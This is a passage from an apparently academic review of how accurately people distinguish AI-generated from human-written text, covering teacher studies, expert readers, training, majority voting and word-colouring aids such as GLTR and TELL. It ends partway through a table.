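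Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. In *TURING*, readers did better on structured and factual formats than on more complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. Chein and colleagues attribute the six-point gap in accuracy between general-interest and science passages to familiarity, since few of their readers knew much science. Structure alone doesn't seem to make generated text easy to detect. Recipes are highly structured, but Clark and colleagues' readers were right on only 55% of them even with GPT-2, less than for stories or news.

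Sometimes a genre is easy to judge only because of how the researchers built the test. In a pilot for Russell and colleagues' study, untrained readers caught 62.5% of generated stories and 56.7% of generated articles. The human stories came from Reddit, where people write "u" for "you" and type in capitals, and the prompt hadn't asked the model to write that way. Someone trying to pass off a generated story as their own would not leave such an obvious difference.

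Readers' accuracy may also depend on whether the content is true. *Interrupting the Chain* reports that readers recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake news as machine-made but only 44.6% of AI-written truthful news. However, the overall rate was 58.4%, almost the same as the rate for fake news alone, so the figure for truthful news seems to rest on a few dozen judgements.

Longer texts seem to be easier to judge, presumably because a model has more chances to make a mistake or repeat a habit. In Chein and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each extra word in an AI text. That rate can't continue for long, but it suggests that 25 more words make a noticeable difference to a short passage. Readers' beliefs about length don't help them, since the profile readers took longer texts as a sign of a person and the questionnaire readers took them as a sign of AI.

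### Teachers and lecturers

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, had 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers read texts by ChatGPT mixed with texts by students. Neither group could identify the generated texts, and both were overconfident, though there were some signs that the experienced teachers made finer and more accurate judgements.

Other results are mostly a little better than guessing. Among the studies that Ramos reviewed, 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, and 17 readers of medical school applications were right about 56% of personal statements. Sixty trainee teachers scored 49.9% on essays in the style of 17-year-olds. Across the studies of application statements and academic writing, the average, weighted by sample size, was 58%. The lowest figure came from 20 university teachers of English, who had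 a 28% chance of spotting a machine translation into Arabic.

*Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* reports more encouraging results from 28 medical educators, who each read four short reflections on clinical placements and attributed 2.7 of them correctly on average, or about 68%. Educators whose four texts were all AI-generated did worst, which would make sense if people hesitate to label every text they read as AI-generated.

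*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* also found that academics could recognise ChatGPT's work. Humanities scholars did this as well as medical scholars did, and style helped readers more than content. *DEDICAITE*, a follow-up with teachers from all university faculties, reports a hit rate of 70% for the earlier study.

The format may explain part of this better performance. Participants in the medical essay study compared two texts by different authors, which is easier than judging one text alone. High school teachers and their students also compared pairs in a study summarised by Chein and colleagues, where the teachers picked out the ChatGPT essay 70% of the time and the students 62%. On the bell-curve model from the first section, 70% on pairs corresponds to only about 64% on single essays, which are what teachers usually have to mark.

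All of these teachers knew that some of the texts might be generated, which isn't how marking normally works. At the University of Reading, researchers added ChatGPT's answers to a real batch of exam scripts without telling the markers. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, the markers gave these answers grades as good as or better than the students' and almost never flagged them. Some markers may have suspected AI but not reported it, because they can rarely prove that a student used it.

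People can be much better at detecting AI when they are warned about it. In a small study of 21 women in Ramos's review, those who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. People can question a chat partner, which gives them more evidence than an exam script does. But if the effect carries over even partly, laboratory results overstate how often people notice generated text in everyday reading.

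### What an average near 50% can hide

A group can average close to chance even when some of its members are very good. If nine readers in ten guess and the tenth is right 90% of the time, the group average is 54%. Chein and colleagues found that scores varied widely around an average of 57%, and the best tenth of readers scored above 70%. Some of those readers must have been lucky, but luck is unlikely to explain all of their scores, since performance on a reasoning test also predicted how well people did.

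The Lancaster quiz allows a rough estimate of how much ability varies between people. If every participant had had the same 64.8% chance of being right on each review, the standard deviation of the scores would have been about 1.85 points out of 15, but it was 2.24. Differences in ability with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points would explain the extra spread, and would put roughly one participant in six above 73% in underlying accuracy. Some of the spread could instead come from differences in how hard each person's set of reviews was.

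Most experiments also give readers little chance to learn. Clark and colleagues' participants saw five texts each. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when readers got tired, but in *Interrupting the Chain* accuracy held steady at about 56%. *TURING* reports a gain of only 0.1% to 0.2% from practice, too small to matter. Repetition alone apparently teaches people little. Immediate feedback didn't help Jakesch and colleagues' participants either, perhaps because the profiles they judged contained so few reliable clues.

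The age of the models also affects these results. Clark and colleagues tested a base version of GPT-3, which lacked the further training that seems to produce much of chatbots' recognisable style. It did not overuse words such as "delve" and "tapestry", so their readers' failure is little evidence about whether people can recognise a modern chatbot. Even *Can Humans Tell?*, published in 2026, used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so their texts should be harder to identify by checking whether they make sense, but many more people have now read enough chatbot prose to know what it sounds like.

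## Choosing, training and combining readers

Most studies that report accuracy near 50% tested ordinary readers. Two teams looked for the best readers they could find, to learn how accurate people can be. Russell and colleagues hired freelance editors to judge English journalism, and Wang and colleagues had language researchers judge texts in nine languages. Both report accuracy around 90%.

### Nine readers and 300 articles

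Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork. Each of them read the same 60 articles of under 1,000 words, one at a time and in random order. Half came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *Scientific American*. GPT-4o wrote the other half, working from the title, subtitle and approximate length of each published article. The readers labeled each article as human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained their choice. They were not told which answers were right.

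Four of the five readers did little better than chance. They had either never used a language model or used one only for tasks other than writing. One of them worked in finance and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, so frequent use alone is apparently not enough to make someone a good detector. The fifth reader edited generated text every day and got 58 of the 60 articles right.

The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth reader. Ten professional writers and editors who often used language models first judged five trial articles, chosen because at most two of the first five readers had judged each one correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, where four of them reached the required score of 54. These four and the fifth reader became the study's five experienced readers.

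So the best-known comparison from this study, in which experienced readers caught 92.7% of the generated articles and untrained readers 56.7%, is partly circular. The experienced readers belong to that group because they did well on those same 60 articles. The false positive rates have the same problem. (Of the two rates that the paper gives for the experienced readers, 4.0% and 3.3%, the second matches the average of their individual rates.)

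The better evidence comes from four later batches of 60 new articles, which were not used to choose the readers. Each table cell gives the share of generated articles that a reader caught, then the share of human-written articles that the reader wrongly flagged.

| Batch | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7%, 3.3% | 96.7%, 0% | 86.7%, 6.7% | 90%, 6.7% | 93.3%, 0% | 92.7%, 3.3% | 100%, 0% |
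| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100%, 0% | 80%, 30% | 100%, 0% | 96.7%, 13.3% | 93.3%, 6.7% | 94%, 10% | 100%, 0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100%, 0% | 86.7%, 10% | 93.3%, 0% | 100%, 10% | 93.3%, 0% | 94.7%, 4% | 100%, 0% |
| o1-Pro | 96.7%, 6.7% | 90%, 10% | 16.7%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 93.3%, 0% | 79.3%, 3.3% | 96.7%, 0% |
| o1-Pro, humanized | 90%, 23.3% | 86.7%, 10% | 0%, 3.3% | 100%, 0% | 93.3%, 0% | 74%, 7.3% | 100%, 0% |

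Average accuracy over the four later batches was about 90%, so the selected readers did have real skill overall. But Reader 3, who had scored exactly 54 on the 60 qualifying articles, trusted informal wording and missed 55 of the 60 articles that o1-Pro wrote. A similar test for choosing readers should therefore include text from recent models and text that someone has tried to disguise. It should also be long, because someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right but almost no chance of getting 54 out of 60.

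The majority vote caught 149 of the 150 generated articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones. It missed one o1-Pro article, in which three readers who relied mostly on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues. The readers noticed the task getting harder. Their average confidence fell from 4.39 out of 5 in the first batch to 4.21 with o1-Pro, and in the last batch they gave 15.1% of answers the lowest possible rating.

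Seeing both versions of a story may have helped them. Each batch contained two versions of 30 stories, one by a journalist and one by a model. The researchers hid the titles and did not tell readers about the pairing, but readers may well have compared two articles on the same unusual subject, such as the mud that baseball teams rub on new balls. The untrained readers could make the same comparisons but did not benefit from them.

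This kind of reading is slow and fairly expensive. The readers got through 8 to 12 articles an hour. They had a week for each batch, which probably helped their accuracy, since Loth and colleagues saw accuracy decline after about 30 texts in one session. Each article cost $2.82 per reader, or about $14 for all five.

### Nineteen researchers and nine languages

The readers in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* were six final-year undergraduates, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers. The undergraduates had spent a year or two researching how to detect generated text. All the readers did the task in-house, and Wang and colleagues say they were measuring an upper limit.

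Their average accuracy was 87.6% over nearly 9,000 items. That average counts small and large tests equally, and weighting each test by its number of items gives about 85%. Individual results range from perfect to chance.

| Test | What the reader saw | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian news | One text of each kind | 1 | 100% |
| Chinese answers on Zhihu (GPT-4o) | One text of each kind | 5 | 99.6% |
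| Chinese school essays | Two texts, each of either kind | 3 | 97% |
| Hindi news | One text of each kind | 1 | 85.2% |
| Russian academic summaries | A single text | 1 | 80% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | One text of each kind | 2 | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | One text of each kind | 1 | 50.7% |
| Arabic tweets in dialect | A single text | 1 | 50.1% |

Sixteen of the study's 21 tests had only one reader, so a low score could mean that the genre was hard or the reader was weak. Several people who judged the same Chinese texts scored within a few points of each other, but they were similar people and the test was easy. Scores also varied with the model, as one Italian reader scored 88% when the AI text came from a Llama model adapted for Italian and 100% when it came from GPT-4o.

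The person who judged the Arabic tweets was right only half the time, despite professional experience with generated text. Tweets give a reader few words to judge by, and the dialects seem to have made the task harder. In Gulf dialect, this reader recognised 81.3% of the human tweets but only 26.7% of GPT-4o's. The researchers attribute the Wikipedia results to training data, since models learn from so much of Wikipedia that they imitate it well.

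### One text or a pair

Of the 21 tests, only the Arabic tweets and the Russian summaries showed readers a single text, and readers averaged 65% on those two. They averaged about 91% on the 17 tests that showed one human-written and one AI-generated text. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the format, but the genres also differed, so the size of the format's effect is unknown.

The bell-curve model from the first section gives a rough estimate that someone who is right on 87.6% of pairs would be right on about 79% of single texts. That is far better than the 57% that Chein and colleagues found for ordinary readers, but worse than the average of about 90% for Russell and colleagues' readers, who labeled texts one at a time.

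The Chinese essay test is the best evidence that the researchers' skill did not depend on comparing two texts. Either essay, both or neither could be generated, so readers couldn't just pick the one that looked more like a machine's work. Three readers still got 97% right. Some experience with the same kind of essay may have helped, and they also knew the models' habits well.

Another drawback of pairs is that readers must choose one text even when the question makes no sense. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot's help, and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Most of the pieces were nearly word-for-word copies of the chatbot's output. Then 251 judges read one piece from each group and chose the one "written by a human", not knowing that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's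 piece 54.1% of the time, and many may have believed they had found a human author.

Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something that measurements of the text did not capture. The supporting statistical test treats the 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 pieces of writing, so one or two unusually convincing pieces could produce a four-point lean. Everyday readers rarely have two texts on the same subject and a guarantee that exactly one is generated, so the figures for single texts usually apply.

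### Why these readers beat the average

The two studies are consistent with the null results. Russell and colleagues' untrained readers judged the same 60 articles under the same conditions as the experienced readers and were right about half the time, as earlier experiments would predict. The difference between the groups must come mainly from the readers themselves, although selecting readers by test score exaggerates it.

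The texts were also easier to judge than those in many experiments. The articles in Russell and colleagues' batches averaged more than 600 words, whereas Milička and colleagues' Czech readers saw about 100 words at a time. All the models in Russell and colleagues' study were chatbots with a recognisable style, unlike the GPT-3 base model whose text fooled Clark and colleagues' readers. Knowing that style helps little with a text as short as a tweet.

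It is less clear what gives people the skill. Russell and colleagues emphasise frequent use of language models for writing, but their best readers were also editors, proofreaders, a content writer and a language teacher, who read closely for a living. Six of the ten applicants with this background did not pass the tests. Among the 254 Czech readers, those who used AI more often did no better. That survey asked about any use of AI, though, and people learn less about a chatbot's prose from looking things up with it than from editing its drafts.

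Experience with one model carries over to others. Four of the five experienced readers had never used Claude, and three of those four identified at least 96.7% of its articles as AI-generated. The one who had used it identified 93.3%.

Knowing the subject seems to help much less than knowing how models write. Ramos lists a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not tell who had written applicants' personal statements, and another in which even professional coaches often failed to recognise a generated half-marathon plan. Both studies were tiny. In a larger experiment, *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested 252 British adults on answers to medical questions, written by doctors on Reddit or by GPT-3.5. People who had diabetes or back pain, or lived with someone who did, were no better than others at telling which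 answers about that condition were generated.

Nobody has yet tested how well experienced readers detect AI-generated text outside experiments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that buyers of books about AI overlap with the kind of reader Russell and colleagues selected. These buyers' accusations in Amazon reviews may therefore be more accurate than other customers'.

Nobody seems to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models and more readers. The closest thing is a small test in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026). A student researcher from outside the project read 120 introductions to applied linguistics papers, one at a time. Sixty were originals, and Claude had written the other 60 for the same papers. The student classified 108 (90%) correctly.

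The student was briefed on how research introductions work. Linguists often describe them as a series of moves, in which the author describes a field, points to a gap in it and then presents the new study. In the larger set of papers, 28% of human authors left out one of these moves, while models nearly always included all three. Human authors sometimes opened with their own study, which none of the 608 generated introductions did. The student cited this structure as a reason in 118 of the 120 judgements and cited style in only 15.

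The student caught all 30 of the introductions Claude wrote from a prompt explaining the same theory of moves, and 24 of the 30 it wrote from a plain prompt. Those numbers imply that the student also wrongly flagged six of the 60 originals. The result is encouraging because structure survives rewording, but it comes from one reader and one discipline. The briefing also seems to have drawn on the same papers the student then judged, so accuracy on new papers would probably be lower.

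### Training and feedback

If skill comes from exposure, training should improve it, but early attempts had mixed results. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how, in the 2019 experiment where raters from an online marketplace did badly, university students did much better after researchers went through several examples with them as a group. The students may simply have tried harder than people earning small sums online. Clark and colleagues later tried three kinds of short lesson: written advice, examples with explanations, and a labelled pair to compare. Accuracy on GPT-3's texts rose only to about 55%, and only the examples with explanations had a statistically significant effect.

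Shulman and colleagues also used annotated examples in their health experiment. All participants first practised on three replies, but only half learned whether they had been right and saw notes on each reply's faults, such as repetition and doubled hedges ("possibly" and "may" in one sentence). The training had no detectable effect. But it was very short, and each person then judged only three replies, so a gain of about five points would probably have gone unnoticed.

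Dugan and colleagues compared two classes of students who played the boundary game. One class received fixed course credit for half an hour of play. The other earned credit in proportion to its score and had a detailed guide to the errors that models make. The second class improved as it played (the correlation between experience and score was 0.42), but the first did not (−0.06). In a survey afterwards, the best predictor of a player's score was whether the player had read the guide.

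The second class had both the guide and the incentive, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and conscientious students are more likely to read a guide. In both classes, the game revealed the true author of every sentence at the end of each round, but this feedback alone evidently didn't help students who earned the same credit however well they played.

The Czech experiment found a stronger result for feedback. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the journal version of that work, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) report giving participants no advice about what to look for. Participants judged 17 pairs of passages. After each pair, half the participants saw the two passages again with labels showing which was human and which was generated. The others learned their results only at the end.

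People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. At that rate, a reader who started at 55% would reach about 74% by the last pair, although the group's actual progress was uneven. On the bell-curve model, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, so the learning was useful but left these readers far less accurate than the experienced ones.

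Much of the gain came from readers giving up wrong ideas. Without feedback, several people were wrong so consistently that they must have been applying a backwards rule. Nobody in the feedback group did this. Readers who got feedback were also less likely to assume that the easier passage was the human one. When the human passage was easier, the odds of a correct answer rose nearly eightfold without feedback, but only 3.4-fold with it.

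Feedback also improved people's judgement of their own answers. Milička and colleagues found almost the same average confidence in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. Without feedback, people who reported maximum confidence were right less than half the time, whereas with feedback the most confident answers were the most accurate. This may matter more to a teacher than the ten-point gain in accuracy, because confident mistakes are the ones that lead to accusations.

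Feedback may have helped the Czech readers but not Jakesch and colleagues' profile readers because the Czech readers could compare two labelled passages on the same subject, and because GPT-4o's writing has patterns that readers can learn. Neither experiment followed people beyond the task, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts or applies to a different model.

Training has so far added about ten points at best, while the gap between Russell and colleagues' two groups of readers was about 40. Someone who needs accurate readers soon should test candidates and pick the best. Those readers may well have been trained in another way, since daily work on generated drafts provides far more examples than 17 pairs.

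### How a vote improves accuracy

When several readers judge the same text, the simplest way to combine their verdicts is to take the majority. Suppose that each of five readers catches a generated text with probability p, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The vote succeeds if at least three of them are right, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five readers are correct. With p = 0.927, they add up to about 99.7%. The same formula gives the chance that at least three readers wrongly flag a human text. If each reader wrongly flags 4% of human texts, a majority will wrongly flag about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,700.

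Voting does much less for weak readers. If five people each catch 56.7% of generated texts and flag 51.7% of human ones, as the untrained readers did, their majority vote catches 62% and flags 53%. Accuracy rises from 52.5% to about 54.6%. Voting lowers accuracy for readers who are wrong more often than right. A panel of five with the 46.6% accuracy of Porter and Machery's poetry readers would be right about 44% of the time.

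According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, a majority vote works only if the individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. The second condition is hard to meet, because people who learned from the same chatbot or the same list of clues tend to miss the same texts.

A paper on groups of AI programs, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), has a formula for this that applies equally to people. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two voters' results is ρ, then the variance of the share of correct votes is

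p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, the variance approaches zero as readers are added, but if ρ is positive, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated readers are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, five readers are equivalent to two and a half independent ones, and no number of readers is equivalent to more than four.

Correlation between readers' errors can limit how much a majority vote helps. Suppose that 5% of generated texts contain none of the clues that five readers know, so all five miss them, and that each reader catches 97.6% of the rest. Each reader then catches 92.7% overall, but the vote catches only 95%, compared with 99.7% if their errors were independent. Adding more readers who know the same clues wouldn't raise the 95% figure.

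Russell and colleagues' readers show no sign of this problem. Given the rates in the table above, the vote should have missed about 1.2 of the 150 generated articles if the readers' errors were independent, and it missed one. But there were too few errors to reveal a moderate correlation. In the boundary game, agreement was 0.25 among all players and 0.40 among the top tenth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dugan and colleagues suggest that good players made similar mistakes, but the higher agreement is only weak evidence of that, because accurate players would agree more anyway by being right about the same passage more often.

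The five experienced readers probably benefited from looking for different things. One looked at names, another at whether quotations sounded natural, and another at the article's flow and how specific its details were, while the remaining two focused on grammar and lists of three. As a result, they made mistakes at different times, and the others could outvote Reader 2's false alarms in the Claude batch and nearly all of Reader 3's misses. If three of the five had trusted informal wording as Reader 3 did, the vote would have caught none of the articles Reader 3 missed.

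It makes sense to choose a panel for variety as well as accuracy. A fourth reader who catches 88% of texts in an unusual way may add more than one who catches 95% in the same way as the first three. Russell and colleagues suggest training all readers to recognise most of the clues, which would probably improve each reader but could also make their mistakes more alike. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

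### Letting readers talk

Readers who discuss a text can share what they noticed, instead of only voting on a verdict. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 49 freelancers from Upwork 14 three-paragraph news articles each. Participants had to find the one paragraph in each article that GPT-2 or GPT-3.5 had written, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They first worked alone, then discussed the same articles by text chat in groups of two or three. Group members could still submit different answers.

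Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8% in groups that simply talked, and from 48.9% to 57.4% in groups where a chatbot asked questions to keep the discussion going but gave no answers. The difference between the two kinds of group was not statistically significant.

These gains are larger than voting would produce. Three independent readers at 45.8% would reach only about 50% by majority vote, and two would gain nothing because a vote can't settle a disagreement between them. So exchanging reasons may have helped, for example when one person pointed out a contradiction the others had missed. But everyone was also reading the articles for the second time, and Lee and colleagues had no group that reread them alone.

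Discussion also carries a risk. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites evidence that social influence can make people's errors more alike, which makes a vote less reliable. A sensible procedure is to have each reader write down a verdict and reasons before hearing from anyone else, as Lee and colleagues' participants did, and then discuss them.

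## Visual aids that mark suspicious words

Most detectors return only a label or a score, but some tools mark suspicious words or give reasons, and leave the verdict to the reader. Their developers have mostly measured how accurate the underlying detector is or how good its explanations look. Far fewer have measured whether the tools make readers more accurate, and those few have found anything from a large gain to none.

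The best-known of these tools is the Giant Language model Test Room (GLTR), which Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) introduced. It colours each word according to how predictable the word was. It gives no overall probability that a text is generated (*Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education*, 2023), so the reader has to interpret the colours.

### How GLTR colours a text

GLTR runs its own language model, called the detection model, over a finished text. The public version used either the smallest GPT-2 or BERT, a model that fills in missing words. With GPT-2, the process has four steps.

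1. The detection model reads the text up to a certain point and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. GLTR sorts those words from most to least probable and finds the one the writer actually used. Its position in the list is its word rank.
3. GLTR colours the word green if it is in the top 10, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise.
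4. The detection model moves on by one word and repeats the process.

The table applies this to the sentence "She took the bread out of the oven and apologised to it." The ranks are invented, but a small model might produce similar ones.

| Word | Rank | Colour | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| took | 40 | Yellow | Many verbs can follow "She" |
| the | 2 | Green | An article often follows "took" |
| bread | 150 | Red | People take many things |
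| out | 4 | Green | One of a few ways to continue |
| of | 1 | Green | Almost fixed after "out" |
| the | 1 | Green | Almost fixed after "out of" |
| oven | 1 | Green | Bread comes out of ovens |
| and | 2 | Green | The sentence could also end here |
| apologised | 3,000 | Purple | Hardly anyone apologises to bread |
| to | 1 | Green | Usual after "apologised" |
| it | 12 | Yellow | People usually apologise to people |

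A language model would be more likely to end the sentence with "and let it cool", which would probably be green throughout. One purple word means little, because a name or a technical term can also be purple. Readers should look at the mix of colours over a whole paragraph.

Human writing shows more red and purple because people choose words to fit what they want to say, and the preceding words often don't suggest those choices. Programs usually choose from the more likely words. A model that samples only from its 40 most probable words can never pick the word it ranks 3,000th, and a different model used for detection will usually rank the first model's choices fairly high too.

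Rank alone can be misleading. Suppose the detection model gives "oven" a probability of 80% and the writer uses "freezer", which is second at 4%. GLTR colours "freezer" green, although it was a surprising choice. GLTR therefore has another colouring, based on the probability of the word used divided by that of the most probable word, which is 0.05 in this example.

A chart above the text also shows entropy, a measure of how uncertain the detection model was before it saw each word. For a set of possible next words w with probabilities p(w), the entropy is

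H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w).

The entropy of a model's next-word prediction is 0 bits when only one word is possible, 1 bit when two words are equally likely, and about 10 bits when a thousand are. Generated text tends to have many low-entropy positions, because predictable words make the next word predictable too. Gehrmann and colleagues found that even at these positions, human writers used improbable words more often than GPT-2 did.

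To test these measures without readers, the researchers compared 150 human-written and 150 generated texts. Words outside the detection model's 100 most likely predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts when the model was GPT-2, and 1.67 times when it was BERT. The researchers then had a program judge texts by the share of words in each of the four colours. Given one random text of each kind, the program ranked the generated one as more machine-like about 87% of the time, compared with 63% for a program that looked only at which words appeared.

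### The experiment with 35 students

Gehrmann and colleagues also tested GLTR with 35 volunteers from a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, and had 90 seconds for the task. Between the two rounds, the researchers gave a short tutorial with a coloured example of human and generated text. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

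This is a large gain for a short lesson, but it is unclear how much of it came from the colours. The round with the overlay always came second, when students had already practised on five texts and had just learned what generated text looks like. That might have helped them without any colours. The researchers assigned texts to the rounds at random, so the later texts were not easier on average. A third group that received the tutorial but no overlay would have helped isolate the effect of the colours.

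Part of the improvement could have come from students becoming more suspicious, because three of the five texts in each round were generated. Two came from GPT-2 and one from Heliograf, an automated system that the *Washington Post* used for local sports results and elections. The other two came from the *New York Times*. A student who called all five generated would have scored 60%, more than the 54.2% that students averaged without the overlay. The researchers also report that, without the overlay, students trusted 56% of all texts, 68.6% of Heliograf's and 51.4% of GPT-2's. If these figures all describe the same answers, accuracy would have been about 47% rather than 54.2%, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong or measure something else.

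The conditions suited GLTR because the GPT-2 texts were generated at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even likelier, and the detection model was a smaller version of the model that generated them. Even so, only 42.1% of the students said the interface made them more accurate.

### Newer models, other settings and memorised text

GLTR relies on the language model favouring likely words, and a user can change that. A higher temperature or a wider choice of words adds red and purple, but Gehrmann and colleagues point out that forcing a model to use improbable words makes its text less coherent. A reader who checks whether the text makes sense may then recognise it as generated even if the colours don't show it.

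The prompt also affects the colors, because the detection model doesn't receive it. If a user asks for a story about a beekeeper written in sailors' slang, GPT-2 may give low probabilities to words that were likely for the chatbot. Gehrmann and colleagues had the impression that the influence of an opening text fades quickly, but hadn't tested this thoroughly. Names and events more recent than the detection model are also likely to be red or purple at first, whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

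GLTR's measurements still differ somewhat between human and chatbot text. In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) trained a program on these measurements and set its cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. On sets with equal numbers of human and AI texts, it was right 84.4% of the time for ChatGPT, 89.8% for GPT-4 and 67.5% for Dolly-v2, an open model. Accuracy also varied with the kind of text. For ChatGPT, it was 97.7% on scientific abstracts and 60% on Wikipedia articles.

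The program had an advantage over a person looking at colours because it had learned from 2,000 pairs of texts of the same kind and by the same model. A reader has to guess how much green is normal for a recipe or a legal notice. In Creo and Ranganath's broader test, which used texts from ten public collections, a detector based on word rank caught only 23.2% of generated texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

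The direction of the signal has also changed before, and future models could change it again. Gehrmann and colleagues report that a 2008 study of entropy found the opposite pattern to theirs, and they attribute the reversal to better language models.

Memorised text causes false alarms. If the detection model saw a passage many times in training, it can predict nearly every word, and the passage turns green even though a person wrote it. In 2023, several news outlets reported that detectors had flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated. Creo and Ranganath suggest users might have forgiven the error if the detector had indicated that the text was memorised. Gehrmann and colleagues reduced this problem in their tests by choosing human texts published close to GPT-2's release or later. Famous speeches, scripture and standard contract clauses can cause false alarms for the same reason.

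### Tools that show several kinds of evidence

Later tools use more than word probabilities. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection*, built one for scientific abstracts. "Mixed-initiative" means that the person and the software take turns. An expert labels a batch of abstracts, then four detection programs label the same batch, and the tool ranks the programs by how often they agree with the expert. Before confirming a verdict, the expert can see which features, such as sentence length or punctuation, drove each program's label and how those features compare with typical human and generated abstracts.

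Four programs were necessary because each worked well only on text from models it had been trained on. The one trained on ChatGPT abstracts correctly classified 95.3% of ChatGPT's text but 57.6% of GPT-2's.

Unlike most developers of such tools, Weng and colleagues tested whether readers became more accurate. Twelve visualisation researchers judged 60 abstracts on their own, 60 using only the programs' labels and 60 with the full tool. The order varied between participants, which avoids the main weakness of the GLTR experiment. Participants were on average 7% more accurate with the full tool than without help, and ten of the twelve improved. Relying on the programs' labels alone was significantly worse than using the full tool or having no help.

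The gain is modest, and the participants had also helped to design the tool. Three quarters of the abstracts were generated, so a more suspicious reader would again have scored higher. The design can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of seeing four more opinions. Ranking programs by their agreement with the expert is also risky, because a program that makes the same mistakes as the expert ranks higher. Participants tended to look for explanations that supported their first judgement, even when the feature in question had contributed little.

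*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that checks text using 22 measurements, including vocabulary, repetition and how predictable each sentence is. The tool lists the strongest evidence for a human author and for an AI author, and a language model turns the list into a short explanation. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts (5.3%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of generated texts caught, was 0.97 out of 1.

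The researchers then asked two language models whether 500 explanations matched the detector's evidence. One approved 98.6% and the other 94.5% of those it managed to judge, but the two barely agreed on which explanations were faulty. The test measures whether an explanation describes the detector correctly, so an explanation of a false alarm can pass. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say the test doesn't show that the tool improves people's judgements.

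An accurate description of a detector may also teach readers very little. In this detector, an average sentence length below about 20 tokens counts towards AI, 20 to 27 towards a human, and 29 to 36 towards AI. Readers could not sensibly apply that rule to other essays, and it may reflect quirks of the training texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used explanations to test whether detectors recognise authorship or only the style of a particular collection.

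### TELL and its reasons

Creo and Ranganath's TELL, the detector that can point out the contradiction in the file-system passage, gives reasons that a reader can check in the text. It copies the text, marks stretches of it as signs of a human or an AI author, and attaches a reason and a score to each. The developers taught a language model this format with about 2,300 examples, then trained it further by rewarding marks that matched the text's true origin and reasons that another language model rated as credible.

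At a false positive rate of 1%, TELL caught 63.8% of generated texts. An open detector from Pangram caught 58.3%, and most others caught fewer. To test the reasons TELL gives, Creo and Ranganath compared its comments on 200 articles from Russell and colleagues' study with those of the experienced readers. Five language models judged the comments on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, and chose TELL's 72.3% of the time.

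No people took part in that comparison, because the researchers lacked the budget. One of the five judges was the model they had built TELL from, although its judgments were close to the average. TELL's comments were longer, which may have helped them. A comment can also be concrete and plausible but still support the wrong verdict.

Creo and Ranganath acknowledge that explanations can anchor people to a detector's mistakes, and they encouraged TELL to mark both human and AI signs in the same text. In some of TELL's failures that they examined, they often found no identifiable sign of whether a human or an AI wrote the text, and a tool that always gives reasons will give them even for these texts.

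### Can readers tell when a detector is wrong?

Explanations are meant to help readers reject a detector's mistakes. Koike and colleagues tested whether they do with four people who study or work on language technology. The participants saw a detector's verdict with its evidence and judged whether the verdict was correct. For each of four detectors, they judged 96 verdicts, half of them wrong.

| Evidence shown | Judgements that were right |
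|---|---|
| Words that most influenced a trained detector | 47.9% |
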